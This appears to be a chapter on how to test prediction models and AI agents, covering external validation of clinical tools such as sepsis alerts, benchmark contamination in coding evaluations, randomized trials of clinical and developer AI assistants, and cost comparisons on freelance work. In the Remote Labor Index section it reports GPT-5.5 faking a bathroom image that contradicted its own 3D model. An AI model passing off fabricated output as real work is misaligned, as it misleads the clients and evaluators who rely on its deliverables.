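Chekroud, Hawrilenko and colleagues (2024), in *Illusory generalizability of clinical prediction models*, ran this kind of test with data from five trials of antipsychotic drugs. They wanted to predict which patients with schizophrenia would be in remission after four weeks. The trials had recruited at 194 sites on four continents, and 1,513 patients had usable results. The model was an elastic net, a form of regression that shrinks the weights of unhelpful variables, and it used 217 variables, including symptoms, blood tests and treatment. The table shows balanced accuracy, which is the average of sensitivity and specificity and is 0.5 for guessing.

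| Patients in the test | Average balanced accuracy | Tests better than chance |
|---|---|---|
| The patients used to build the model | 0.72 | 5 of 5 |
| Held-back patients from the same trial | 0.60 | 3 of 5 |
| Patients from a different trial | 0.54 | 3 of 20 |
| Patients from the fifth trial, with a model built on the other four | 0.54 | 2 of 5 |

Even the 0.60 may be too high, because the researchers tried 400 settings of the method and kept the one that did best on those same held-back patients. Chekroud and colleagues say that most prediction studies test only on data from their own sample. If a study like this one had done the same, it would have reported a modest success.

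They offer three possible reasons for the failure. The patients may have differed too much between trials, the trials may have collected the wrong data or too little of it, or the outcomes may depend on details such as how each trial recruited and treated people. Hieronymus, Hieronymus and colleagues (2025) argue for a simpler explanation in *Predicting Remission in Schizophrenia Using Machine Learning*. They say the models had too many variables for the number of patients.

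To test this, the researchers mixed together patients from 18 trials, including the original five, so that differences between trials couldn't explain a poor result. An elastic net with 33 variables (30 symptom scores, age, sex and treatment) had an average balanced accuracy of 0.58. When they added 184 simulated variables that carried no information, the accuracy fell to 0.54, the same as in the original study. They also trained a model combining five methods on 4,384 patients, and it scored 0.68 on 1,508 patients from three trials not used in training.

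This is good evidence that surplus variables alone could have caused the failure, but it doesn't rule out a contribution from differences between trials. All the trials tested risperidone or the closely related drug paliperidone, so even the three new trials were not very different from the training data. The researchers also picked the 33 variables partly because those variables had done well in earlier analyses.

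Other psychiatric models have kept their accuracy elsewhere. *Ensuring generalizability and clinical utility in mental health care applications* built models on 594 people with established schizophrenia and 323 with a first episode of psychosis, then tested each group's models on the other group. Balanced accuracy for predicting remission was between 63.5% and 65.7%. *Predicting Undesired Treatment Outcomes With Machine Learning in Mental Health Care* used data on 6,452 patients from three Dutch organisations. Its models had AUCs of 0.77 to 0.80, both at the organisation where they were built and at the other two. This was an easier test, since all three organisations provide basic mental health care in the same country.

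Performance probably doesn't usually collapse completely when a system is tested on outside data. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* cites a review of deep-learning systems in which most did worse on such data, but only about a quarter of the studies reported a drop of more than 0.10.

### Sepsis Watch in four Ohio emergency departments

Duke University in North Carolina trained Sepsis Watch, a neural network, on its own patients from 2014 and 2015 and has used it since 2018. In *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025) tested it on 205,005 visits made in 2020 and 2021 to the emergency departments of Summa Health, a community health system in Ohio. They concluded that it performed well there "with little variation". Their preprint, *Evaluating the Portability of SepsisWatch*,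 gives the results for each department.

| | Akron City | Barberton | Green | Wadsworth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of department | At a hospital | At a hospital | Stand-alone | Stand-alone |
| AUC | 0.919 | 0.906 | 0.960 | 0.928 |
| Sensitivity, if 20% of alerts are real | 76% | 71% | 27% | 61% |
| Positive predictive value, if alerts catch 60% of cases | 24% | 23% | 16% | 20% |

The AUC varies little, but at the same positive predictive value the alert catches 76% of cases in one department and 27% in Green, which has the highest AUC and the lowest sensitivity. This is probably because sepsis is rarer there. As in the tests of Epic's second version, visitors with minor problems raise the AUC, but together they can set off many false alarms. The 27% makes Green look worse than it is, because accepting alerts that are real 16% of the time instead of 20% raises its sensitivity to 60%. A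 manager there would still need these local figures to choose a threshold.

The test was a success for a model that had moved to another state, to community hospitals and to patients from five years later. It is hard to tell whether the model lost accuracy in the new setting, because the preprint's AUCs for Duke range from 0.83 to 0.94. Most of the researchers work at Duke, so the test was not independent. They also counted patients as having sepsis only if a doctor had ordered a blood culture, so the model was partly predicting whether doctors would suspect sepsis.

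The researchers didn't compare Sepsis Watch with Epic's model or another commercial alert, which would have required contracts with the vendors. They could have compared it with a simple score based on vital signs without a contract. The study therefore shows that Sepsis Watch can work in Ohio, but not that Summa Health should prefer it to a free score.

### One outside test or repeated local ones

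Van Calster and colleagues' objection to calling a model "validated" applies even after many outside tests. Patients and measurements vary between places and change over time, so good results from dozens of varied sites wouldn't guarantee that the model works at the next one. They also question journals' requirement that every new model come with "an external validation", because researchers can meet it by reporting one favourable site.

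Youssef and colleagues want to replace the single outside test with tests that each hospital runs itself before using a model and repeats afterwards. The hospital would first run the model on its old records. It would then run it silently on current patients, compare the predictions with what happened, and adjust the model if necessary. They think people should be suspicious of some models if they perform identically everywhere. Hospitals in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai treat different patients in different ways, so it would be surprising if a model predicted readmissions equally well in all three.

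The two groups disagree less than their papers' titles suggest, since Van Calster and colleagues also recommend a local test before use. But tests at other hospitals are still useful. A hospital can't try every product, and results from many sites help it decide which ones to try. A small hospital may also take years to collect 100 cases of a rare outcome, so it has to rely partly on evidence from similar hospitals.

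Retesting a model gets harder once staff can see its alerts. *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* notes that Sepsis Watch may prompt staff to act on patients who never develop sepsis, and that those actions then enter the data Duke would use to update the model. Local data used to adjust a model also can't test it fairly afterward, so the hospital needs data from later patients to check the adjusted version.

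Many US hospitals do some local testing. Nong and colleagues (2025) found that 65% of hospitals used predictive models, and that 79% of those got models from the company that supplies their electronic records. Of the hospitals using models, 61% had checked accuracy on their own patients and 44% had checked for bias. The University of Minnesota School of Public Health reports that better-funded hospitals that built their own models were more likely to run these checks. The hospitals that depend most on a vendor's figures may therefore be the least likely to check them.

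The more recent *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports a higher figure, with 71% of hospitals using predictive AI in 2024.

| Type of check, among hospitals using predictive AI in 2024 | For all or most models | For at least some models | Respondent didn't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 71% | 82% | 15% |
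| Bias | 57% | 74% | 21% |
| Evaluation or monitoring after launch | 58% | 79% | 18% |

The share of hospitals checking all or most of their models for accuracy rose from 63% in 2023. Hospitals reported these figures themselves, usually through the chief information officer, and only 51% responded to the survey. "Checked for accuracy" could mean anything from a careful silent trial to a quick look at last month's alerts. The published figures also don't show how many hospitals compared the model with a simpler method.

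### Agents on private and newly written tasks

For an agent, a new site can be another codebase, company, website, language or set of tools. SWE-bench Verified draws on only 12 projects, so testing an agent on held-back tasks from it would be like testing a clinical tool on held-back patients from the same few hospitals. Models have probably also seen those projects in training.

*Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026) disguised the repositories in SWE-bench Verified to measure how much coding agents rely on recognising the project. Success fell by 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points, depending on the model, and changing the names in the code had the largest effect of any single disguise. The agents also took more steps, over 80% of them spent exploring the code. The underlying tasks were the same, so harder problems can't explain the drop. But familiar names also help a reader understand code,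 so memory may not account for all of it. An agent with a high score on the public version would still solve most of the disguised tasks.

Other researchers write new tasks or keep some of them private. *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025) has 731 public tasks, 276 from the private code of startups, and 858 that its developers are holding back to test for overfitting later. The held-back tasks resemble the public ones but come from different repositories, so they are a fairly clean test of whether an agent's performance carries over to new code. The startup tasks differ from the public ones in more ways, because they come from different companies with different habits and their code is private.

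For *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), working engineers wrote 100 tasks and could not use bugs already fixed in public. The solutions are unpublished, and 76 of the tasks are private. But most tasks start from recent public code, so a model may have been trained on the surrounding program even though it can't have been trained on the answer. The benchmark is therefore closer to a test on code from a later period than to a test on an unfamiliar company's code.

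Scores on public and private benchmarks are hard to compare directly because the tasks and grading can also differ. On *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a repaired version of the public tasks, the best agents solve up to 99.4%, while the best score at the launch of FrontierCode 2.0, which keeps its tasks private, was 45.5%. Most of that gap could come from FrontierCode's stricter grading and larger tasks. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* blocks agents from downloading the published fixes, but a model could still have memorized them.

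A tester can separate unfamiliarity from difficulty by giving both sets of tasks to someone who hasn't seen either, such as a group of programmers:

$$\text{loss from unfamiliarity} \approx (\text{agent's drop}) - (\text{programmers' drop})$$

Suppose an agent falls from 80% on public tasks to 55% on new ones, while programmers fall from 75% to 65%. The new tasks seem to be about 10 points harder, which leaves about 15 points of the agent's drop to unfamiliarity. This assumes that harder tasks affect people and agents equally, which is only roughly true. A minimal agent can't replace the programmers in this comparison, because it uses the same model, trained on the same data. It is still worth running on the new tasks to see whether the elaborate scaffold keeps its advantage.

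The same problem affects benchmarks that release new tasks regularly. *OS-Omni* (2026), which tests agents that operate computers and phones, describes a plan to publish its tasks in waves of 300, each harder than the last. An agent's score could fall from one wave to the next even if the agent had memorised nothing.

### When the model or scaffold is replaced

A hospital's regression stays the same until somebody changes it, but a company's agent may get a new model or scaffold every few months. In *Coding Agents Have Converged*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined 254 published SWE-bench results and found that the same model's score could differ by as much as 29.8 points between scaffolds. The top thirty entries on SWE-bench Verified were within 8.8 points of one another. Different teams submitted these results, so other settings may have varied too, but a new scaffold could still make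 an old test result worthless.

*Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) isolates the effect of updates by keeping one model fixed and running 35 successive releases of the scaffold Qwen Code on the same 50 tasks, twice each, for a total of 3,500 runs. Few buyers could do this or repeat a full outside validation after every update, but they can run a short test on cases they have already graded.

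When two versions of an agent are about equally accurate, the paired 95% interval used to compare the agent with the rule becomes simpler. With *n* cases, and a share *q* that exactly one version gets right, it is roughly

$$\pm 1.96 \sqrt{\frac{q}{n}}$$

The table assumes that *q* is 10%.

| Cases in the repeat test | Margin of error |
|---|---|
| 50 | 8.8 points |
| 200 | 4.4 points |
| 1,000 | 2.0 points |
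| 5,000 | 0.9 points |

With 200 requests, the retailer would very probably notice if an update made the agent 10 points worse, but it could easily miss a 3-point drop. Rare errors are even harder to detect. If a new version makes no serious mistakes in *n* cases, the true rate could be as high as about 3/*n*, which is 1.5% for 200 cases.

Old requests are best for comparing two versions of the agent, because the retailer already has the earlier version's answers and can compare them with the new version's, request by request. Old requests can't show whether customers have changed, so the retailer should also grade the agent and the simple rule on some recent requests. If both get worse, the requests have probably become harder or the policy has changed. If only the agent gets worse, the update is the more likely cause.

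### Simple rules need outside tests too

The Framingham model, a simple formula for the risk of developing high blood pressure, came from a study in Massachusetts. *Development of risk models of incident hypertension using machine learning* tested it on 17,852 people in Norway. The formula ranked them by risk about as well as new machine learning models did (AUC 0.79), but it overestimated their risk so much that its net benefit was negative at higher predicted risks. After a simple recalibration, its net benefit was close to that of the best new model.

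Recalibration can be as simple as fitting two numbers, *a* and *b*, on local cases to turn each predicted risk *p* into a corrected risk *p*′:

$$\log\frac{p'}{1-p'} = a + b\,\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Changing *a* raises or lowers all the risks, and changing *b* makes them more or less extreme. As long as *b* is positive, the patients stay in the same order, so the AUC doesn't change. Anyone who compared the new models only with the original Framingham formula would have credited machine learning with a gain that fitting two numbers could mostly match.

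The refund rule has a similar weakness. A second retailer allows returns for 60 days and refunds final-sale items if they are faulty. The first retailer's rule, which was right 91% of the time there, is right on only 80% of 1,000 audited requests at the second. The agent, which has the second retailer's written policy in its prompt, gets 88%. A vendor could truthfully report that its agent beat the rule by 8 points at an outside site.

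That comparison is unfair, because only the agent has the local policy. The second retailer uses other audited requests to refit the rule, with a new time limit and a new condition for final-sale items. The refitted rule gets 90% on the same 1,000 test requests. If the agent and the rule again differ on 110 requests, the agent's result is between 4.1 points worse and 0.1 points better than the rule's. The retailer can't be sure that the rule is more accurate, but the rule costs far less to run.

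The case for using the agent is stronger at a shop that has just opened. With no past requests to audit, the shop can't refit the rule or check it. If its policy and customers resemble the second retailer's, it can expect about 80% from the borrowed rule and 88% from the agent. It could also write a new rule from its own policy. It should test that rule against the agent as soon as it has enough requests to grade.

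## Testing the agent in real use

A test on old requests measures how often an agent is right, but not what customers and staff do with its answers. With sepsis alerts, accuracy has not always matched benefit. In 2019 MetroHealth, a health system in Cleveland, randomly chose which emergency patients' doctors would see a sepsis alert, and the patients whose doctors saw it did better. Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, identify the alert as Epic's score, which had missed two in three sepsis cases at Michigan.

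### A weak score that seems to have helped patients

*Improving Timeliness of Antibiotic Administration* (Tarabichi, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) followed 598 adults over five months. All received the hospital's standard sepsis care. For 285 of them, a high score also triggered a flag in the record and a notification to a pharmacist in the emergency department.

| Median result | With the alert | Standard care |
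|---|---|---|
| Time from arrival to antibiotics | 2.3 hours | 3.0 hours |
| Days alive and out of hospital, of the next 28 | 24.1 | 22.5 |

Chance alone would rarely produce either difference. Doctors gave no more antibiotics or fluids overall, so the false alarms don't seem to have led to much unnecessary treatment.

The pharmacists may be the reason a weak score could help. In *How to Use an Early Warning System for Sepsis*, Cheney describes how the pharmacist read the patient's chart and talked to the doctor. If they suspected sepsis, the pharmacist hurried along the blood tests and antibiotics. The pharmacist therefore needed only a quick look at a chart to deal with a false alarm, and was responsible for getting the drug to the patient when the alarm was real. In a statement from Case Western Reserve University, Yasir Tarabichi complained that recent studies had assessed the score "in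 isolation", which isn't how a hospital would use it.

That is a fair criticism of anyone who treats a poor AUC as proof that an alert is useless. But the trial tested the score and the pharmacist together, so it can't show how much the score contributed. A pharmacist notified by SIRS, the free four-measurement rule, might have done just as well. Epic's score may also have worked better at MetroHealth than at Michigan, since its second version later had a higher AUC at MetroHealth than at three other health systems. And 1.6 extra days out of hospital is a large benefit from giving antibiotics 42 minutes sooner, so a larger trial might well find a smaller one.

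### Ignoring a tool, trusting it too much and working around it

An accurate tool can also fail to help. Penda Health runs clinics in and around Nairobi, where clinical officers with three years of training and a year's internship see most of the patients. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studies Penda's AI Consult tool, which uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to review notes as the clinician types them. If it finds a serious problem, the clinician must acknowledge a red alert before continuing.

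In the first month, clinicians who saw the alerts left serious problems uncorrected almost as often as colleagues whose alerts were hidden. Penda reviewed the red alerts and found them generally good. But the software was often slow, and some clinicians wrote their notes after the patient had gone to collect the medicine, so the advice came too late to use. Penda sped up the software, coached people to type during the visit and showed each clinician how they compared with their peers. Clinicians then corrected many more of the problems. Testing GPT-4o's accuracy on written cases would not have revealed the slow software or the late notes.

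Staff can also trust the agent too much. Suppose a clerk at the retailer gets 93% of refund requests right and the agent gets 88%. A busy clerk who accepts every suggestion will also get 88%, so the retailer will have paid for an agent that makes its decisions worse. A clerk who uses the agent only as a prompt to look again might beat 93%, even though the agent itself still scores 88%.

### Four designs and what each one compares

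| Design | What the tester compares | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Silent running | The tool's hidden answers with the outcomes, and with a simpler method's answers | Nobody acts on the answers |
| Before and after | Results since the launch with earlier results | Other things change too |
| Staggered introduction | Groups that have the tool with groups still waiting for it | The first groups may not be typical |
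| Randomization | Groups formed by chance | People may drop out, or the tool's influence may reach the control group |

The table lists the designs from weakest to strongest, but a silent run is still worth doing first. It takes few resources, can't harm anyone, and lets you test every method on the same cases.

Some studies compare people who responded to the tool with people who didn't, which is a weaker test of whether the tool works than any of the comparisons above. TREWS, another sepsis alert, monitored 590,736 patients at five hospitals, and according to HealthDay News (2022) the analysis focused on 6,877 patients it had flagged before they received antibiotics. Boussina and colleagues summarise the result as fewer deaths, less organ failure and shorter stays when a clinician confirmed the alert. Every patient in that analysis had an alert, so the comparison can't show what would have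 happened without one. Doctors may also confirm an alert faster when the patient's sepsis is obvious or the department is quiet.

#### Before and after

Boussina and colleagues studied COMPOSER, a neural network that alerts nurses to possible sepsis, at two emergency departments in San Diego. They compared 5,065 patients with sepsis from the 705 days before the launch with 1,152 from the 145 days after it. Their main result was a drop of 1.9 percentage points in the share of patients who died in hospital, or about 22 fewer deaths.

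The recorded death rate fell by much less, from 10.3% to 9.5%. That is about nine fewer deaths among the 1,152 patients, and a simple 95% interval for the change runs from about 1 point worse to 3 points better. The 1.9-point figure compares the recorded 9.5% with the 11.4% that a statistical model predicted without the alert, based on earlier trends, the season and how ill the patients were. More than half of the reported benefit is therefore a predicted rise in the death rate, from 10.3% to 11.4%, that the researchers think the alert prevented.

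They may be right, because the alert ran from December to April and a winter rise is plausible. But both departments used the alert, so there was no comparison group from the same months to show whether deaths would have risen without it. Deaths fell significantly at only one of the two hospitals. The researchers also didn't look at patients without sepsis, some of whom may have been given unnecessary antibiotics because of the alert.

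The study has better evidence that care changed. The share of patients who received the full set of recommended sepsis treatment was 53.4%, compared with an expected 48.4%, and it rose in both departments. The study's comparison of times to antibiotics is weak evidence. For a typical 80-year-old man, the time was 7.7 hours when the nurse promised to notify a doctor immediately and 14.5 hours when the nurse suspected no infection. Nurses presumably call a doctor sooner for patients who look infected, and those patients would get antibiotics sooner anyway.

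Before-and-after studies of simpler sepsis alerts have had mixed results. In *Does implementation of an early warning trigger system result in earlier administration*, the share of patients who got appropriate antibiotics before reaching intensive care rose from 37% to 66%. The study had only 78 patients, and the researchers say they can't rule out an effect of time, as interest in sepsis was growing. *The Ramathibodi early warning score as a sepsis screening tool* (Suttapanit, Dangprasert and colleagues, 2022) found that a new screening score at a Bangkok hospital did not get antibiotics to patients any sooner.

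#### Staggered introduction

A company that can't give a tool to everyone at once can use the teams still waiting as a comparison. Suppose the first support team to get an AI assistant goes from solving 10 problems a day to 12, while a team still waiting for it goes from 10 to 11. A before-and-after study of the first team would attribute both extra problems to the assistant, but the waiting team's gain shows that one of them would have been solved anyway, perhaps because customers were asking easier questions that month.

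*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 customer-support workers whose employer introduced an AI assistant in stages. Workers with the assistant resolved 15% more issues per hour on average. Less experienced and less skilled workers improved in both speed and quality, while the most skilled became slightly faster but their quality fell slightly. The study measured how an assistant affects people's work, so it doesn't show how well an agent would answer customers alone.

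A single hospital can get some of the same advantage by switching a tool on and off. In *Effect of Automated Real-Time Feedback on Early-Sepsis Care*, Leisman, Deng and colleagues alternated weeks with and without sepsis alerts for a year. This spreads both conditions across every season, but staff may remember what they learned from the alerts during the weeks without them.

#### Randomization

Randomization removes most of these doubts because only chance decides who gets the tool, but the tester still has to choose what to randomize. Tarabichi and colleagues randomized patients, so the same doctors could treat patients with and without alerts. Penda randomized clinicians. Among those who had the tool, the share of visits that started with a red alert fell from 45% to 35%, which suggests that they learned to avoid the mistakes that trigger one. If Penda had randomized patients, those clinicians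 would also have treated the control group better, and the tool would have looked less useful than it was.

That choice costs precision, since patients of the same clinician tend to have similar results. With *m* patients per clinician and a correlation of *ρ* between their outcomes, the trial needs more patients by a factor of

$$1 + (m - 1)\rho$$

With 91 patients each and a correlation of only 0.01, the factor is 1.9, so the trial needs nearly twice as many patients.

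### Giving the control group the best cheap alternative

A randomized trial can make a tool look too good if the control group gets nothing new. *Implementing a Collaborative Sepsis Protocol on the Time to Antibiotics* (Rehmani, Memon and Al-Gammal, 2014) describes a Saudi hospital that introduced a treatment protocol without any prediction model. The average time from recognising severe sepsis to giving antibiotics fell from 140 to 68 minutes. This was a small before-and-after study, and a protocol that starts once doctors recognise sepsis can't find the cases they miss. But if a hospital launches an alert and a protocol together, it should also give the protocol to the control group, so that the trial measures only the effect of adding the alert.

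The same problem arises when a company adds AI to software that already works. Suppose a school gives a random half of its pupils a maths program with an AI tutor and gives the other half nothing, and the first half gains 5 points more on the exam. The program might have produced the same gain without the tutor. To find out what the tutor adds, the school has to give the control group the same program with the tutor switched off, and the same amount of class time.

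### Software developers with and without AI

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial run for METR in which 16 developers did 246 tasks on mature projects they had worked on for an average of five years. A random draw decided for each task whether the developer could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% interval 2% to 39%).

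This was a surprising result, but it applied to experts working on code they knew very well with the tools of early 2025. METR started a larger trial that August, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who did more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports how the time per task changed with AI:

| Developers | Change in time | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original group, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
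| Returning developers, from August 2025 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| New developers, from August 2025 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

METR considers the later figures unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to join, and 30% to 50% of those who took part said they had held back tasks they didn't want to risk doing without AI. One developer completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to work without AI.

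Developers expected AI to help most on the missing tasks, so the real gain is probably larger than the table shows. METR agrees, but says its data are only very weak evidence of how much larger. Developers' own estimates wouldn't settle the size of the gain, because METR found in the first trial that such estimates can be quite unreliable. People who ran several agents at once also struggled to say how long any one task had taken.

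The first trial compared AI with the developers' existing process. By late 2025, many of them normally worked with AI, so banning it created an artificial condition. A company whose programmers all use agents today would learn more by randomizing between two agents, or between an elaborate agent and a minimal one. If it still wants to know how much AI helps compared with no AI, it could try METR's suggestions, which include short, intensive experiments with better pay, or fixed tasks that the developers don't choose.

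### An AI assistant in Nairobi's clinics

Penda gave AI Consult to a random half of its clinicians in a trial that covered almost 40,000 visits to 15 clinics in early 2025. Doctors who didn't know which clinicians had the tool rated the notes from 5,666 of the visits. Korom and colleagues report that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer errors in diagnosis, or about one fewer in every 18 visits, and 13% fewer in treatment. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of the AI group's patients said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance.

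OpenAI paid for the study, took part in the analysis and chose the doctors who rated the notes. The ratings could also be too high, because a tool that prompts clinicians to write fuller notes can make their care look better on paper than it was.

A separate trial in 16 clinics therefore measured patient outcomes. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They randomized 103 clinical officers and counted treatment failures within 14 days. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the control group (2.0%). The Gates Foundation funded the trial, according to the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*.

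After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, although the raw failure rate was slightly higher with AI. This can happen when patients in the two groups are spread unevenly across clinics. One clinic supplied 23% of the AI group's patients but only 9% of the control group's, and if its patients did worse whoever treated them, the raw rates would make the AI look worse than it was. The 95% interval for the adjusted result runs from 45% lower odds to 8% higher, so the trial doesn't show that the tool helped patients, but it makes a large effect unlikely. Agweyu and colleagues put the plausible range at between 13 fewer failures and one more per 1,000 patients.

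A modest benefit is very hard to detect when only 2% of patients have a treatment failure. A trial needs about 10,800 patients per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 2.0% to 1.5%. Randomizing clinicians multiplies that by 1.9, to about 20,500 per group, more than four times as many as this trial had. For deaths and hospital stays, which are rarer, Agweyu and colleagues cite an estimate of over 100,000 patients.

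In a review of 2,000 visits, the trial did find that clinicians with AI were more likely to record an appropriate diagnosis and treatment plan. The model cost about 4 cents per patient, while antibiotic spending was about 15 cents lower.

Clinicians again made limited use of the advice. Experts judged 92% of a sample of 1,000 red alerts to be mostly or entirely safe and appropriate, and 4% to be unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The experts thought 72% of these decisions about whether to follow the advice were unjustified. The trial added no incentives to use the tool, whereas Penda had coached clinicians in the earlier study. A clinic chain that coaches its staff might therefore benefit more from the tool.

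Penda's control group was also hard to beat. In 2019 and 2020, Penda had added reminders based on simple decision trees to its records software. Together with other improvements, the reminders raised adherence to treatment guidelines from 40% to over 90% within a year. AI Consult might help more in clinics that have never had such reminders, but a decision tree could provide part of the benefit there.

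Individual cases can make a tool seem more or less valuable than it is. Michigan Public (2026) reports that a clinical officer named Njeri heard a whoosh in an infant's chest and referred the child to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. Njeri credits AI Consult and says of the sign, "That's something I would have missed on any other day." Njeri may well be right, and one such case could matter more than hundreds of better notes. But the trial found no clear difference in how often patients died or went to hospital, with 14 such events in the AI group and 17 in the control group. GPT-4o is an old model, and a current one might do better.

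### Agents on paid freelance work

The Remote Labor Index comes closer to testing whether an agent can replace a human worker. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and Scale AI, a data company, collected 240 projects that clients had paid freelancers to do, such as animations, floor plans and data analysis. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* page, the projects represent over 6,000 hours of work worth more than $140,000. An agent's automation rate is the share of projects on which people judge its work to be at least as good as the professional's.

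| Model | Automation rate |
|---|---|
| Best at the benchmark's release | 2.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The first four figures come from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, and the last three from Anthropic's November 2026 comparison, as reported in Hinchcliffe's *The Looming Labor Cliff* (2026). The rise took about a year and came partly from better scaffolds, including a second agent that criticises the first one's work until it accepts the work or the budget runs out.

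The professionals' work is a strong baseline, and it comes with a price, so costs can be compared too. The average project paid about $580. The Center for AI Safety let Fable 5 spend up to $150 per project, so at a success rate of 15.8%, each acceptable result cost at most

$$\frac{\$150}{0.158} \approx \$950$$

With the same limit, a success rate of 41.3% would bring this down to about $360. The true costs are lower because most projects didn't reach the limit. But a client also has to work out which results are acceptable, which isn't easy. An automated judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted 6.3%. In one of these projects, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom, and the picture didn't match its own 3D model.

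These projects were already finished, so the benchmark leaves out what happens when a client changes their mind or answers a question. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave agents tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and judged them by the standards Epoch applies to people. The best two models scored 65% on average. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a later round with six models, including those two, and none met the standard for an employee. It would take a trial like METR's to find out whether a report that gets two-thirds of the points saves an employee time or takes longer to repair than to write from scratch.

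### Agents compared with earlier agents

AI companies often report progress by comparing their new models with their own earlier ones. Suppose a company finds that its agents now complete 40% of the research tasks its staff give them, up from 20% six months ago.

The staff were giving the agents real work, so the rise could mean that the agents had become more useful, but the staff may also have changed which tasks they handed over. If they learned what agents are good at, the rise overstates the improvement. If they began handing over harder tasks, the rise understates it. The figures also don't show how often a person or a fixed script would have completed the same tasks, or whether the research as a whole went faster. To find out, the company would need to compare teams or projects with different access to agents over the same months.

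METR studied the speed of Anthropic's research as a whole and estimated that the company is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. It was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change. But this is a before-and-after comparison with no control group working without AI, the same weakness as in the COMPOSER study. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers can't check much of the reasoning.

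### Trading and forecasting

Agents that trade shares or forecast events need live tests, because a model tested on past events may have seen the outcomes in its training data. Both tasks have simple, strong baselines. Testers can compare a trading agent with holding an index fund, and a forecasting agent with the average prediction of a crowd.

For trading, the difficulty is how long a live test takes. Suppose an agent truly beats the index by 3 percentage points a year after costs, but the gap between them varies from year to year with a standard deviation of 15 points. The number of years before the average lead is clearly distinguishable from luck is roughly

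$$\left(\frac{1.96 \times 15}{3}\right)^2 \approx 96$$

A vendor who advertises one good year, or the best of ten agents after a month, has given almost no evidence that its agent beats the index. An agent that takes more risk than the index tends to beat it in a rising market, so a fair test compares the agent with an index investment of equal risk.

Forecasting can give an answer sooner, since a tester can ask hundreds of questions that resolve within weeks. The tester should record the agent's probability and the crowd's at the same moment, before the outcome is known, and compare their squared errors. If an event happens, a forecast of 80% has a squared error of 0.2² = 0.04, and one of 70% has a squared error of 0.09. An agent that can see the crowd's forecast can match it by copying, so a tie isn't evidence of skill. A more useful test is whether an average of the two forecasts beats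 the crowd alone. Forecasts about the same election or war tend to be right or wrong together, so they provide less evidence than the same number of forecasts about unrelated events.

### A rule that calls on the agent for unusual requests

At the first retailer, the two-condition rule was right on 91% of old requests and the agent on 88%. They may be good at different kinds of requests, so the retailer could let the rule decide ordinary ones and send only unusual ones to the agent. *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* describes a similar division of work tried in hospitals. COMPOSER first gives each patient a sepsis score. A language model then weighs 19 possible conditions, including several that look like sepsis, but only if the score falls in an uncertain range.

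The retailer has to define "unusual" using conditions that software can check, such as a missing delivery date, a box ticked for a faulty item, or a request up to five days late. If the agent could overrule the rule on any request, it might treat too many as exceptions, as Goldberg's judges did with the broken-leg problem. Suppose the definition covers 150 of the 1,000 audited requests.

| Correct decisions | Ordinary (850) | Unusual (150) | All (1,000) |
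|---|---|---|---|
| Rule alone | 820 | 90 | 910 |
| Agent alone | 760 | 120 | 880 |
| Rule, with the agent for unusual requests | 820 | 120 | 940 |

The combination is right 94% of the time, even though the agent alone is less accurate than the rule. It uses the agent for only 15% of requests. Among the unusual requests, there are 35 that only the agent gets right and 5 that only the rule gets right. By the paired formula, the combination's lead over the rule is 3.0 points, give or take 1.2. If the retailer chose its definition of an unusual request after seeing these results, it needs to check the gain on new requests.

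Because software makes all these decisions, the retailer can run the three methods in the background on every new request and have auditors grade a sample. Comparing accuracy this way takes fewer audits than a live trial, which would need about 1,200 audited requests per group to reliably distinguish 91% accuracy from 94%.

The live trial would measure effects that a silent run can't show. The retailer would randomly assign customers to the rule, the agent or the combination, and leave a fourth group with the clerks who handle requests now. It should randomize by customer rather than by request, so that nobody gets two different treatments. For each group, it would record the cost of wrong decisions, how many customers appeal to a person, how many staff hours those appeals take and whether the customers buy again. The agent might lose fewer customers than the rule because it explains its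 refusals, or more because people resent arguing with software.

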